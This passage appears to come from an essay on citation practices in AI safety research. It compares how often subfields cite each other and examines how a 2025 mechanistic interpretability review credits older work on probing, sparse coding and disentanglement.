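Here $C_{ij}$ is the number of citations from subfield $i$ to subfield $j$, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of papers in each, and $N$ and $C$ are the total numbers of papers and citations. Safety was not a separate subfield, but someone could add it. If safety made up 2% of all papers and evolutionary computation 5%, we would expect 1,000 of every million citations to go from safety to evolutionary computation by chance. If the actual number were 300, the ratio of actual to expected citations would be 0.3.

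Low citation between fields is weak evidence of neglect, because it also occurs elsewhere in AI. Machine-learning papers cited each of the other four AI subfields at no more than 0.3 times the rate expected by chance, while computer vision papers cited one another at 5.3 times the expected rate. Yet machine learning also had the most varied references of the five subfields, with about 30% of them going to the older statistical disciplines.

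Given these base rates, a missing reference in a safety paper is weaker evidence of a problem specific to the safety community. The share of older references in NLP began to fall in 2014, two years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, and other AI subfields followed a similar course. Someone who studied only safety papers could easily have blamed forums or effective altruism for a change that was happening across AI. But the existing figures are averages for machine learning, so they don't show whether safety researchers miss relevant older work more or less often than their colleagues do.

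### One review from 2025

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is only one paper, but it can illustrate what better credit might look like. For this survey of unsolved problems, Apollo Research combined the views of contributors from AI companies, non-profits and universities. They include Casper, who had accused the community of renaming old ideas, and Nanda, whose guide had credited activation patching to the wrong paper. They also include Geiger, who worked on causal abstraction, Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University, and David Bau, who had earlier studied networks that process images.

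In their introduction and their opening discussion of neurons, they treat four older lines of work rather differently:

| Older work | How the opening pages credit it |
|---|---|
| Probing | They cite Belinkov's 2022 review among surveys that classify interpretability methods |
| Mediation analysis | They cite the 2024 survey that organises interpretability research around it |
| Sparse coding | They use the established name "sparse dictionary learning" but support it with recent papers |
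| Disentanglement | They cite a 1981 work by Geoffrey Hinton on a related idea, but not the 2012 work by Bengio and colleagues that Casper had named |

Sharkey and colleagues' treatment of polysemantic neurons clearly improves on the practice Casper had criticised. They connect these neurons with Hinton's theoretical work and with studies of animal brains from 2007 onwards, so a reader learns that the idea is decades old. They also acknowledge the complaint that "mechanistic" is partly a cultural label, and say they use the word in a technical sense. Later in the review, they warn in a section heading that probes "detect correlations, rather than causal variables", which NLP researchers had been saying for years.

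Sharkey and colleagues' references also show why a program could not do this work alone. In one passage, they cite a 2021 paper by Zeyu Yun and others for the point that a model's representations may extend over several layers. That paper applied dictionary learning to a language model two years before the method became popular in the safety community, so a program that sorted references by subject would count the citation as credit to sparse coding.

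The review is weak evidence of a trend, because people expect a review to cite more widely than a research paper, and few research papers have contributors from so many places. Comparing it with an earlier review from the same community would be fairer than comparing it with the papers that Casper and Belinkov criticised.
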